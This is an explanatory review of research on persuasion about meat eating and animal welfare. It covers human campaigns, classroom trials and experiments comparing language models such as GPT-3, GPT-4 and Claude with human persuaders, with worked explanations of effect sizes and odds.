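# How well language models persuade people on contested moral questions such as diet and animal welfare

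## What was known about persuading people on meat and animals, and how persuasion is measured

Language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude, are AI systems that have learned to write and converse from a large body of text. They can argue for almost any position on request, and researchers have run a growing number of experiments on how much these arguments change what people believe and do. Most of the experiments concern politics, but a few concern eating meat, the treatment of farm animals, and moral status (whether a being's interests matter morally for their own sake).

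Campaigners, teachers and psychologists were trying to change minds on these subjects long before the first chatbot experiment on meat. Their results provide a baseline for judging what a language model adds, and their trials show how easily researchers can overestimate how well a message works.

### Why meat is a hard case

Most people dislike animal suffering, yet most eat meat, a combination psychologists call the meat paradox. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) cites a representative US survey in which 49% of respondents supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet only about 3% to 5% of American adults call themselves vegetarian, according to polls cited in *Rationalizing meat consumption* (Piazza, Ruby and colleagues, 2015), and some of them admit to eating meat occasionally. Ignorance may explain part of the mismatch. In the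 survey on bans, 58% agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, although by one estimate 99% of these animals live on factory farms.

Motivation probably explains another part. People feel discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, when their conduct clashes with their beliefs, and they can relieve it by changing either one. Someone troubled by slaughter can give up meat or come to think that the animals matter less. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern* (Cornish, Raubenheimer and McGreevy, 2016) describes research in which people credited animals with fewer mental abilities the more edible they rated them.

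Meat-eaters also have arguments ready. The psychologist Melanie Joy proposed in 2010 that they defend eating meat as natural (humans evolved to do it), normal (nearly everyone does it) and necessary (health requires it). Piazza and colleagues added a fourth defence, that meat is nice to eat. They asked 176 meat-eating students for three reasons why eating meat is acceptable, and independent raters classed 83% of the answers under these "4Ns". The share was 91% among 107 adults recruited online, and "necessary" was the most common defence in both groups. In later studies by the same team, meat-eaters who strongly endorsed the 4Ns felt less guilt about their choices. *Rationalisation of meat consumption in New Zealand adolescents* reports that agreement among non-vegetarians ranged from 51% for "necessary" to 65% for "nice".

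A persuader therefore faces several kinds of resistance. Nutritional evidence can answer the claim that people need meat, but not the claim that it tastes good. Even a sound argument doesn't change what a person's family and friends eat.

### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasive effect is the change in an opinion or action that a message or conversation causes. Nobody can observe what a person would have thought without the message, so experimenters randomly assign participants to groups and compare them. One group receives the persuasion, and the control group usually reads a neutral text or chats about an unrelated subject instead.

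In an invented example, a group of people rate their support for eating meat on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a language model that argues against it, and rate their support again. Their average falls from 60 to 52. A control group chats about gardening instead, and its average falls from 60 to 57, perhaps because answering the same question twice made people think harder about it. The persuasive effect is the 8-point drop in the first group minus the 3-point drop in the control group, or 5 points. A researcher without a control group would have reported 8 points, overstating the effect by 60%.

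On such a scale each step is one percentage point. The same unit serves for shares of people or of meals, where it means one more in every hundred. Studies that use different scales need a common measure, and most use the standardised effect, or Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the answers (their standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). If the spread in the example is 20, then

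d = (57 − 52) / 20 = 0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The same 5 points would give d = 0.5 if the answers had a spread of only 10, so d depends on both how much people differed to begin with and how far they moved. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. When the interval includes zero, they cannot rule out that the message had no effect.

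Even with a control group, researchers can mistake a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, for persuasion. Someone who has just finished a conversation about slaughterhouses can guess what those answers are and may give them. People who chatted about gardening don't have the same reason to change their answers, so the demand effect becomes part of the difference between the groups. Researchers try to limit it by promising anonymity, hiding the purpose of the study, or measuring what people do instead of what they say. Many also preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data so that they cannot pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

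None of these measures separates persuasion by reasons from manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. People can examine reasons and reject them. A sound argument and an invented statistic could each move the chat group by the same 5 points.

### What human persuasion has achieved

In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) pooled the most rigorous trials they could find. They included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. Each trial also had to have at least 25 people in each group or, where researchers assigned whole classes or sites, at least ten of those. Thirty-five papers qualified, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants. Most of the interventions were persuasive messages in leaflets, articles,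 videos or lectures. A few changed menus or put up signs about how popular the vegetarian dishes were.

The pooled effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. With the spread of 20 in the invented example, that would be 1.4 points. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy*, a summary for animal advocates, restates it as roughly one person in 50 cutting down. Appeals to animal welfare had the smallest effect of the persuasive messages, at 0.03, compared with 0.08 for health and 0.09 for the environment. Even these figures may be too high, because journals publish positive and statistically significant results more readily than null ones. After Green and colleagues corrected for that bias, the overall estimate fell to 0.01, and its confidence interval included zero.

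Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger pooled effect, 0.25. Those trials did not record whether participants ate more chicken and fish instead. Green and colleagues think this switch is likely, and it could leave animals worse off.

The team summarised its work in a forum post, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*. One reader objected that a small effect is still an effect, and that a cheap intervention can be worth paying for. Green replied that the original papers themselves reported 95 of the 112 results as null. He conceded that many of the trials were too small to detect a slight change, and that marginal changes are probably possible. They mainly disagree about what counts as success, since neither expects an argument to transform the diets of a large share of its audience.

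Haile and colleagues gave pamphlets to 685 students on an American campus. Half received *Compassionate Choices*, which describes factory farms and asks readers to stop eating meat, and the others received a pamphlet about puppy mills that did not mention diet. Cashiers already recorded the main ingredient of each meal bought with a student card, so the researchers could track about 200,000 purchases over two academic years without relying on self-reports. They found no overall effect, and could rule out a reduction in meat of 1.9 percentage points or more. Men bought 2.4 points less poultry and fish in the semester of the pamphlet and women about 1.5 points less beef, but both changes disappeared after two months. The researchers had not expected this pattern and doubt that it would replicate. They also note that a pamphlet costs seven cents, so even an effect too small for their trial to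 detect could justify the expense. The same reasoning would apply to arguments from a language model, if they are as cheap to deliver.

A documentary did no better in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed Americans either *Good For Us*, a 20-minute film with footage from factory farms and slaughterhouses, or a motivational talk of the same length. Twelve days later, they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated food survey, which included questions about sweetened drinks and refined grains as decoys. They had not asked about diet at the start because that would have revealed the study's purpose, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average anyway. The documentary changed consumption of animal products by less than an ounce a week, with a confidence interval from a 6-ounce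 reduction to a 5-ounce increase. In a later experiment, the team added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email, and recruited people interested in nutrition research, but again found no effect on eating.

The best results come from classrooms. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In one week, some students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional advocacy video. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. Campus receipts were available for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to exclude snacks, the share containing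 meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Very few students became vegetarian, but many seem to have eaten a little less meat, and the effect lasted at least several weeks.

The trial assigned students to groups only partly at random, and the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians. When the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group chose a vegetarian or vegan item. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, then repeated the experiment with mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while its share stayed level in a comparison group of students from outside the courses. Purchase records existed for only 113 of the students taught, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but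 its direction matched the earlier trial.

Haile and colleagues suggest that a class succeeded where a pamphlet with much the same message failed because the class involved more time and engagement. By their account, a pamphlet takes 5 to 15 minutes to read, if the student reads it at all, while a discussion makes people test the argument against their own objections. A chatbot can also offer that kind of exchange. But a class also has a teacher and peers, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not separate the influence of the arguments from that of emotion or other people.

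### Opinions, intentions and eating

The classroom trials changed opinions as well as purchases. In the 2020 experiment, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. The correlation between agreement and meat purchases was −0.13, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Even for a stated plan to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food, the correlation was only −0.22.

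The 2021 experiment gives a second sign that opinions and purchases can change separately. Half of the discussion meetings opened with an eleven-minute film of factory farms. Agreement rose by similar amounts with the film (from 35% to 51%) and without it (from 37% to 56%). But meat fell from 51% to 37% of larger purchases among students who saw the film, and only from 50% to 47% among those who did not, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With so few students, this contrast is suggestive at most. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that a class may change what people do without changing what they believe, for instance by prompting someone who already disapproved of factory farming to choose a vegetarian lunch.

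Stated intentions are an even less reliable guide to what people eat. Mathur and colleagues ran one of their documentary experiments with the looser methods of earlier research, asking viewers straight after the film what they planned to eat in the coming week. Viewers were 242% more likely than the control group to say that they would cut down. The same film had not changed actual consumption when the researchers hid the purpose of the study. The gap could arise because some viewers meant what they said but fell back into habit, and because others gave the answer the film invited.

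The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of arguments. In *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, Bianchi, Dorsel and colleagues (2018) found written appeals to animal welfare more promising than messages about health or the environment, based on two studies that measured intentions, neither of which measured eating. In the later meta-analysis, which counted only eating, animal welfare came last. When Green and colleagues also included 22 studies that had narrowly missed their standards, some of which measured outcomes immediately, the pooled effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

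Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 72.7% of British students who had watched a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29.4% of the control group. The study measured an actual food choice, but only at a single meal, so it doesn't show whether students ate more meat later to compensate. Practical help can also reduce meat consumption where argument alone has not. In the trial *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, about 58 people received meat substitutes and behavioural support, and halved their meat consumption in four weeks. A smaller reduction remained four weeks after the help ended.

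Economists call it a consumer-citizen gap when people vote to ban a practice but keep buying its products. A message that doesn't change what anyone buys might therefore still change how people vote. The distinction between attitudes and actions matters just as much for language models, because later trials found that their effects on the two were uncorrelated.

### When moral appeals backfire

A message can also push people away from its conclusion. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (*Science Communication*, August 2026) found that an appeal to animal welfare raised the intention to buy plant-based meat only among people with little attachment to meat, and lowered it among other people. A campaign may therefore repel the people it most needs to reach, though this study again measured intentions rather than purchases.

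Graça and colleagues (2026) found that an environmental appeal could backfire. They asked some participants to reflect on how their meat eating might conflict with their concern for the environment, and gave some an action plan with practical suggestions for eating less meat. The action plan made people less willing to cut down. Both prompts increased reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense pressure on their freedom to choose. Faunalytics' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!* describes a close link between feeling pressured and being less willing to change. The result is awkward for campaigners, who often treat practical tips as a harmless part of their message. *Good For Us* ended with links to such tips.

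Other evidence of backfire is more ambiguous. In the 2020 classroom trial, students who had read Singer's case for giving luxury money to charity were less inclined than the meat ethics group to say they would avoid spending on luxuries (d = −0.25). They may have resented the challenge, or they may have understood better how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts ordinary restaurant meals as luxuries. Green reports a small average backlash in the rigorous evaluations that animal charities have published of their own work, but this does not show that every campaign did harm. The many null results are also ambiguous, because an average near zero can hide some people who moved towards the message and others who moved away from it.

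## GPT-3 and GPT-4 against human writers and debate opponents

The first large experiments on persuasion by language models compared them with people. Between late 2022 and early 2024, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 against members of the public, political consultants and live debate opponents. Most of the topics came from American politics, though one debate topic was whether animals should be used for scientific research. Models first matched people at persuasion in these experiments, but the result depended on which people they faced. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now obsolete, and AI has since beaten far stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it moved opinions 6 percentage points further than elite debaters did.

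### GPT-3 and the amateur writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022. The first concerned a ban on smoking in public places. The researchers asked GPT-3 for messages of about 200 words that could persuade a reader to support the ban, and collected 50. They collected another 50 by giving the same request to people who already favoured the ban, recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public are paid to take part in studies. The researchers promised $100 to whichever of these people wrote the most persuasive message.

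Some participants then read a message by GPT-3, and others read one by a person. Another group read GPT-3 messages chosen by 300 people, who each read five and picked the one they thought most convincing. A control group read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing.

Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Compared with the control group, GPT-3's messages raised support by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. The second experiment used a newer version, GPT-3.5, and a ban on assault weapons, which divides Americans much more sharply. The model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Bai and colleagues could not distinguish either difference between model and human messages from chance, and in both experiments the data fitted the hypothesis of no difference more than 20 times better than the alternative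 they tested. Human filtering helped a little at most, since the picked messages raised support by an average of 0.9 points more than the unpicked ones, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 argued for a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration, and raised support by 3.2 points. This experiment had no human-written messages, so the finding that the model matched human writers is based on two policies.

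These shifts are small, and people gave their ratings immediately after reading. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) reports that Robb Willer, one of the researchers, thinks effects of this size would not by themselves "destabilize society". Willer worries more about polarisation, because GPT-3's messages worked best on people who already agreed with them. In an exploratory analysis, the effect grew by about half a point for every ten points of prior support. The animal welfare appeal for plant-based meat had a similar weakness.

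Bai and colleagues also asked readers to rate how ethical the smoking and weapons bans were. GPT-3's messages raised those ratings by 3.1 points over the control group, almost exactly as much as the human messages did. So a model could shift moral judgements about a policy, at least slightly and for a few minutes. Part of the shift might be a demand effect. Bai and colleagues think this unlikely to explain everything, because earlier research found few demand effects in similar online survey experiments, but they did not test for it. Knowing that an AI wrote the messages can hardly have affected the results, since 94% of those who read the model's messages about assault weapons thought a human had written them.

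### GPT-4 and the political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with eight consultants who had worked on political messaging, rather than with amateurs motivated by a $100 prize. Both sides wrote arguments of fewer than 200 words for and against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration.

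The readers were 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Each read one message per issue, all from the same type of author, and rated their support only afterward. The control group gave their ratings without reading anything.

The team also tested whether GPT-4 would be more persuasive if it wrote as a partisan. For some groups it wrote as a Democrat or Republican, using that party's language and beliefs without naming the party. Playing a member of the reader's own party made little difference, even though people tend to listen to those who resemble them and earlier research had found that arguments work better when they appeal to the audience's own moral values. Compared with plain GPT-4, the role made messages 1.2 points more persuasive when they argued for a proposition and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one, and either difference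 could be due to chance. This may be because readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The role did seem to help with some claims. Messages that called elections rigged were 4.3 points more persuasive when GPT-4 played the reader's own party than when it played the other one.

Against the consultants, plain GPT-4 had an average lead of 3.0 points when arguing for the propositions and 2.4 points when arguing against them. The averages hide a clear split, however, which appears when the results of Hackenburg and colleagues are broken down by position:

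| Position argued | Usual political side | GPT-4's lead over the consultants (points) | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | Right | 6.3 | Yes |
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.1 | Yes |
| Deportation is a good solution | Right | 3.4 | Only before correcting for the number of tests |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.5 | No |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.9 | No |
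| Deportation is a bad solution | Left | −0.1 | No |

All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. GPT-4 beat them only on right-leaning messages, where they were arguing against their own side. These messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which gives no sign of less effort, but the consultants may simply have been worse at making a case they rejected. Each position also had only three human messages, so one weak message could lower the consultants' result. Consultants also often work in teams for weeks, on slogans or speeches rather than paragraphs of eight to twelve sentences. The left-leaning messages are the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants.

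Readers had meanwhile become more likely to suspect that AI had written a message, but they had not learned to tell which messages it wrote. About 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages attributed them to AI, compared with about 5% in the experiment on assault weapons a year earlier. However, 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages also attributed them to AI.

### A ten-minute debate with GPT-4

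*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, tested the model in debates, where it could answer objections, rather than through a single written message. In 600 short written debates held between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans each faced either GPT-4 or another participant.

The choice of topics took some care. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the same experiment, explain that they began with 60 questions from debating websites and similar sources. They wanted questions that anyone could argue about without doing research. Twenty US residents rated each one, and the researchers dropped the ten on which people agreed most and then the twenty that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength of opinion, defined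 as the average distance between the raters' answers and the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale:

S = (1/N) × Σ |3 − Aᵢ|

Here N is the number of raters and Aᵢ is rater i's agreement, from 1 to 5. If half the raters answered 1 and half answered 5, S would be 2, its highest value, even though the average answer would be neutral. The researchers then formed three groups of ten topics by strength of opinion. The weakest group included whether the penny should stay in circulation, the middle group included whether animals should be used for scientific research, and the strongest group included whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

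Each debate followed the same steps:

1. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
2. Every five minutes, the website matched those who were ready with a person or with GPT-4, and drew a topic and a side for each at random. In half of the conditions the opponent could see the participant's survey answers, which allowed personalisation.
3. Before learning their side, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
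4. Both sides had four minutes for an opening argument.
5. They had three minutes for a rebuttal.
6. They had three more minutes for a conclusion, in which they could answer the rebuttal or restate their case.
7. Participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the truth.

Participants were assigned sides at random, so many defended views they did not hold. To measure persuasion, the researchers recoded the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. For example, if a participant defending animal research rated the proposition 4 before the debate and 3 afterwards, the recoded ratings would be 2 and 3, a move of one step towards the opponent.

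### What an 81% rise in odds means

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it could see the survey answers. Compared with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In an invented example, if a third of the people who debate another person end up at 4 or 5 on the recoded scale, their odds of doing so are 0.5. An 81.2% rise takes the odds to 0.906, which is a chance of 0.906/1.906, or about 48%. The share of people at 4 or 5 has therefore risen from 33% to 48%, an increase of less than half, not of 81 percentage points.

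Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of comparisons, leaving out those in which the two were equally persuasive. This percentage follows from the same odds of 1.812 to 1, since 1.812/2.812 is 64.4%. Two equally good debaters would each score 50%. The figure does not measure how many people changed their minds.

On the five-point scale itself, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 of a step, but it moved people less than that from where they began. In the working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, those who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 of a step away from their opponent's position, while those who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 towards GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's advantage therefore came from people moving away from their human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants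 partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own case before reading the other side's. The experiment had no neutral control group, so it measures only GPT-4's lead over human opponents.

Without the survey answers, GPT-4's lead shrank to 21.9%, with a confidence interval from −16.2% to 77.3%, which is compatible with no lead. People who could see their opponent's details did no better than people who could not, perhaps because they had only minutes to use them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, so the GPT-4 results are not enough to conclude that personalisation is what makes AI persuasive.

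The human debaters may have been at an unfair disadvantage, because they had to type against the clock and often argue for a side they disliked. Personalised GPT-4 still led by 122.8% against opponents whose assigned side matched their real opinion, but the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3% because there were so few of these debates. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage.

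Participants also recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Adjusting for these guesses reduced GPT-4's lead only slightly, to 70.2%. The people it was compared with were paid survey participants, and Salvi and colleagues suggested bringing in competitive debaters next.

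### Why the debates on animal research cannot stand alone

The experiment included too few debates on animal research, the topic closest to diet and farming, to show how persuasive GPT-4 was on it. Each topic came up in exactly five debates for each type of opponent, so only five of the 20 debates on animal research were against personalised GPT-4. If one person in those five had answered a single step differently, the average would have changed by 0.2, more than half of GPT-4's entire advantage across all topics. The results are also harder to interpret because sides were assigned at random, so GPT-4 defended animal research in some debates and opposed it in others.

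Salvi and colleagues pooled the topics by strength of opinion so that each group of ten had 50 debates per type of opponent, enough to detect a large difference. Personalised GPT-4 kept a clear lead on topics with weak and medium opinions. On topics with the strongest opinions, its lead was 64.2%, but the interval ran from −14.7% to 216.1%. Because that range includes both no advantage and one far larger than the overall advantage, the result is weak evidence that firm opinions are harder for GPT-4 to change.

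The result for the middle group can't be applied to animal research alone either, because it also draws on nine other questions. The groups were based on raters' answers in an earlier survey and, according to the working paper, corresponded poorly with the strength of the debaters' own opinions.

### How the early contests add up

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including those of Bai and Salvi. It found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The difference was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09) in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

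The studies' results varied much more than chance would explain, though, so the tie is an average of wins and losses. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the model, subject and format together, models did better in conversations than in single messages. They warn against relying on this finding because they had only twelve results, and an analysis with several factors can too easily fit so few. In the same analysis, GPT-3 came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before the contests with elite debaters.

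### Different arguments with similar effects

Models and people reached similar results with rather different texts. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, readers thought the model's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, and thought the human writers were more inclined to tell stories. The human writers often used "I", while the models almost never did. GPT-4 also argued more analytically in the debates, where its human opponents told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

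Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, looked more closely at arguments from an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. People and the model Claude 3 Opus had written short arguments about 56 claims, one of which was that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and had proved about equally persuasive. Carrasco-Farré first measured how hard the arguments were to read, using the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

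grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability score estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. Claude's arguments scored 13.3 and the human ones 12.2, a gap of about a year. Bai and colleagues had found almost the same gap for GPT-3. Claude also used a more varied vocabulary. This is surprising if easy texts persuade better, as much earlier research suggests. Carrasco-Farré proposes that a demanding text may make readers think harder or may seem more substantial.

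The second difference was that Claude used more moral language. Carrasco-Farré used a dictionary of words linked to moral concerns, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating, and counted an average of 12.1 per argument by Claude and 9.9 per human argument. The word "suffering" appeared 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in the human ones. Claude's texts were no more positive or negative in tone than the human ones.

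That last contrast needs some care, especially as evidence about animals. Every word count that Carrasco-Farré reports is a multiple of three, and the 672 entries for Claude equal 56 claims times four styles of instruction times three. The dataset probably lists each argument three times, once for each reader. If so, "suffering" appeared 37 times and 3 times, and the statistical tests treated copies of one text as separate texts, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The dictionary also doesn't distinguish animal suffering from human suffering, and most of the claims were not about animals.

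The counts also don't show that moral words persuade, because Carrasco-Farré compared how the texts were written and didn't test how any feature affected readers. Carrasco-Farré suggests that the difficulty of Claude's prose may have offset some of the benefit of its moral language. Appeals to animal welfare have done little to change what people eat, so a model that brings up suffering more readily isn't necessarily better at changing diets.

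### Essays on care robots and the four-day week

One small study suggests that people's ethical worries may persist after they read a model's arguments. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) studied 62 master's students of English at Sapienza University in Rome, most of whom were not native speakers. In April 2025, each student pasted a fixed request into the free version of ChatGPT and read the essay it produced. Half received an essay arguing that society should encourage the use of robots to care for the elderly, and the other half received one arguing that a four-day week raises productivity. The students answered questions about their essay's subject before and after reading it.

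Of the 30 students who read about robots, more than half (18 in one part of the paper, 16 in another) said they now saw more benefits. Their concerns changed less: 14 reported no change, 9 had fewer concerns and 7 had more. Raffini and colleagues take this as a possible sign of "general human resistance to persuasion" on ethical issues. They add that the essays played down the ethical objections and answered them weakly. For example, one essay's only answer to the worry that robots might dehumanise old people was that a balanced approach was needed.

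The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Concerns persisted or grew in 21 of the 30 students, but they persisted or shrank in 23, so more students became less worried than became more worried. The study had no control group, so the essays may not have caused these changes. It also had no human-written essays, so it cannot show that ChatGPT handled ethics worse than a person would have. The students judged their own changes in concern, which people may not do accurately. Bai and colleagues, with thousands of randomly assigned readers, did find that a model's messages made policies seem more ethical, but only by about three points.

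Of the 30 students who read the essay about care robots, 7 became more concerned, compared with 3 of the 31 who read about the four-day week. Raffini and colleagues link this to the deeper ethical questions that care robots raise, but the comparison does not establish that this is the cause. The robot essay was about what society should do, while the other was about effects on productivity. The subjects also differ in how much emotion they stir up, as the researchers acknowledge, and with about 30 students in each group, a gap of four people could easily be chance.

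## Chatbot conversations about eating meat and going vegan

Most experiments in which people discuss their diet with a language model are small, and those on meat are smaller than most experiments on political topics. They also rely heavily on what people say right after the conversation, which has been a poor predictor of what they eat.

### Which beliefs about meat changed

Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about meat before and after a brief conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Their 2024 working paper describes the conversation as open-ended, so participants did not all hear the same argument. Afterwards, participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat and weaker beliefs that eating it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not measurably weaken. Meat-eaters usually defend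 their diet with these four beliefs, known as the "4Ns".

The pattern is plausible. A chatbot can answer the claim that people need meat with nutritional evidence, and it can point out that a practice isn't right just because humans evolved to do it. It can hardly deny that most people eat meat, and arguments don't change how meat tastes. Weakening the belief that meat is necessary would matter, since this is the most common of these defences. But someone who gives up that belief can still eat meat because they like the taste and the people around them eat it.

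The changes in the four beliefs may differ less than they appear to. With 101 people answering twice, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.28 standard deviations of the individual changes, so it could easily miss smaller shifts in "normal" and "nice". One change can also fall just inside the threshold for statistical significance and another just outside it, so showing that one belief moved more than another requires comparing the two changes directly.

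### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The reported changes compare people's earlier and later answers, not their answers with those of a control group, so some of the change might have happened without ChatGPT. The risk of a demand effect is also high, because people answered the same questions about meat before and after a conversation about it.

Only some of the four beliefs weakened, which is slight evidence against a pure demand effect, since a participant who wanted to please could have lowered their ratings of all four. But a demand effect could also produce this pattern, because it's easier to concede a point about nutrition out of politeness than to pretend not to like meat.

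Karakaş and Jaeger preregistered the study and published the data and analysis script (Jaeger and Karakaş, 2025, *Replication Data for*). Other researchers can therefore check the calculations, but no analysis can supply the missing comparison. The before-and-after figures also cannot show whether a leaflet or a friend would have done as well as ChatGPT, or whether anyone ate differently the following week. Karakaş and Jaeger call the study a proof of concept and offer it as a blueprint for later work.

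### GPT-4 and the vegan dilemma

*Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human persuaders, but only in role-play. The researchers recruited 33 people through the freelancing website Upwork and social media. Eleven acted as persuaders, and the other 22 played characters who were unsure whether to attend graduate school, go vegan or buy an electric car. The researchers chose these dilemmas because they are fairly apolitical and have no obvious right answer.

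GPT-3.5 wrote seven characters for each dilemma. Theo, for example, is a 35-year-old graphic designer who is happy to cook but allergic to nuts. Jenna, a retired school principal, dislikes cooking and has a husband who isn't vegan. The players introduced themselves in character to an "advisor" and discussed the dilemma by text. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 1 to 10 how likely their character was to make the change.

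The advisor was either one of the human persuaders or GPT-4, and knew nothing about the character at the start. In the vegan conversations, the advisor had to persuade the character to look into veganism. The researchers told GPT-4 to avoid lists, write at most five sentences per message and not reveal that it was an AI. They also delayed its replies by 10 to 15 seconds. Nearly all the players still recognised GPT-4 from the speed, quantity and style of its messages.

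Each character had one conversation with a person and one with GPT-4, which made 42 conversations in total and 14 about veganism. Chockkalingam and colleagues report the results for each dilemma, so it is possible to separate the vegan conversations from the rest:

| Average per vegan conversation | Human persuader | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the character's likelihood of going vegan | +0.4 | +1.4 |
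| Pleasantness rating | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Words | 106 | 363 |
| Duration (minutes:seconds) | 14:22 | 10:32 |
| Remarks about taste | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Remarks about health | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Remarks about convenience | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Remarks about money | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remarks about the environment | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across all three dilemmas, GPT-4 raised the ratings by 1.1 points and the human persuaders raised them by 0.5. GPT-4's lead was 1.0 point on veganism, 0.7 on graduate school and 0.1 on electric cars.

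The vegan result comes from seven conversations per persuader. Averages of 1.4 and 0.4 correspond to totals of about 10 and 3 points, so one player answering three points differently would have moved an average by more than 0.4. Different people also played the same character in the two conversations, and their starting ratings differed by 1 point on average, as much as GPT-4's lead. The result is consistent with GPT-4 being a better advocate for a vegan diet than an ordinary person, but seven conversations each are far too few to establish that. There is also no way to tell how much of either change came from persuasion, because there was no control group.

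### Empathy, questions and practical help

Players rated their conversations with GPT-4 as more pleasant than those with the human persuaders, with averages of 8.0 and 6.9 across the three dilemmas. Chockkalingam and colleagues conclude that the players perceived GPT-4 as more empathetic, but the players did not rate empathy, and a quick, helpful adviser can be pleasant without seeming empathetic.

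The researchers also counted sentences that agreed with the player or acknowledged a concern. GPT-4 wrote 4.6 of these per conversation, and the humans wrote 2.0. But GPT-4 wrote more of almost everything, and these sentences made up a slightly smaller share of its output (18%) than of the humans' (21%).

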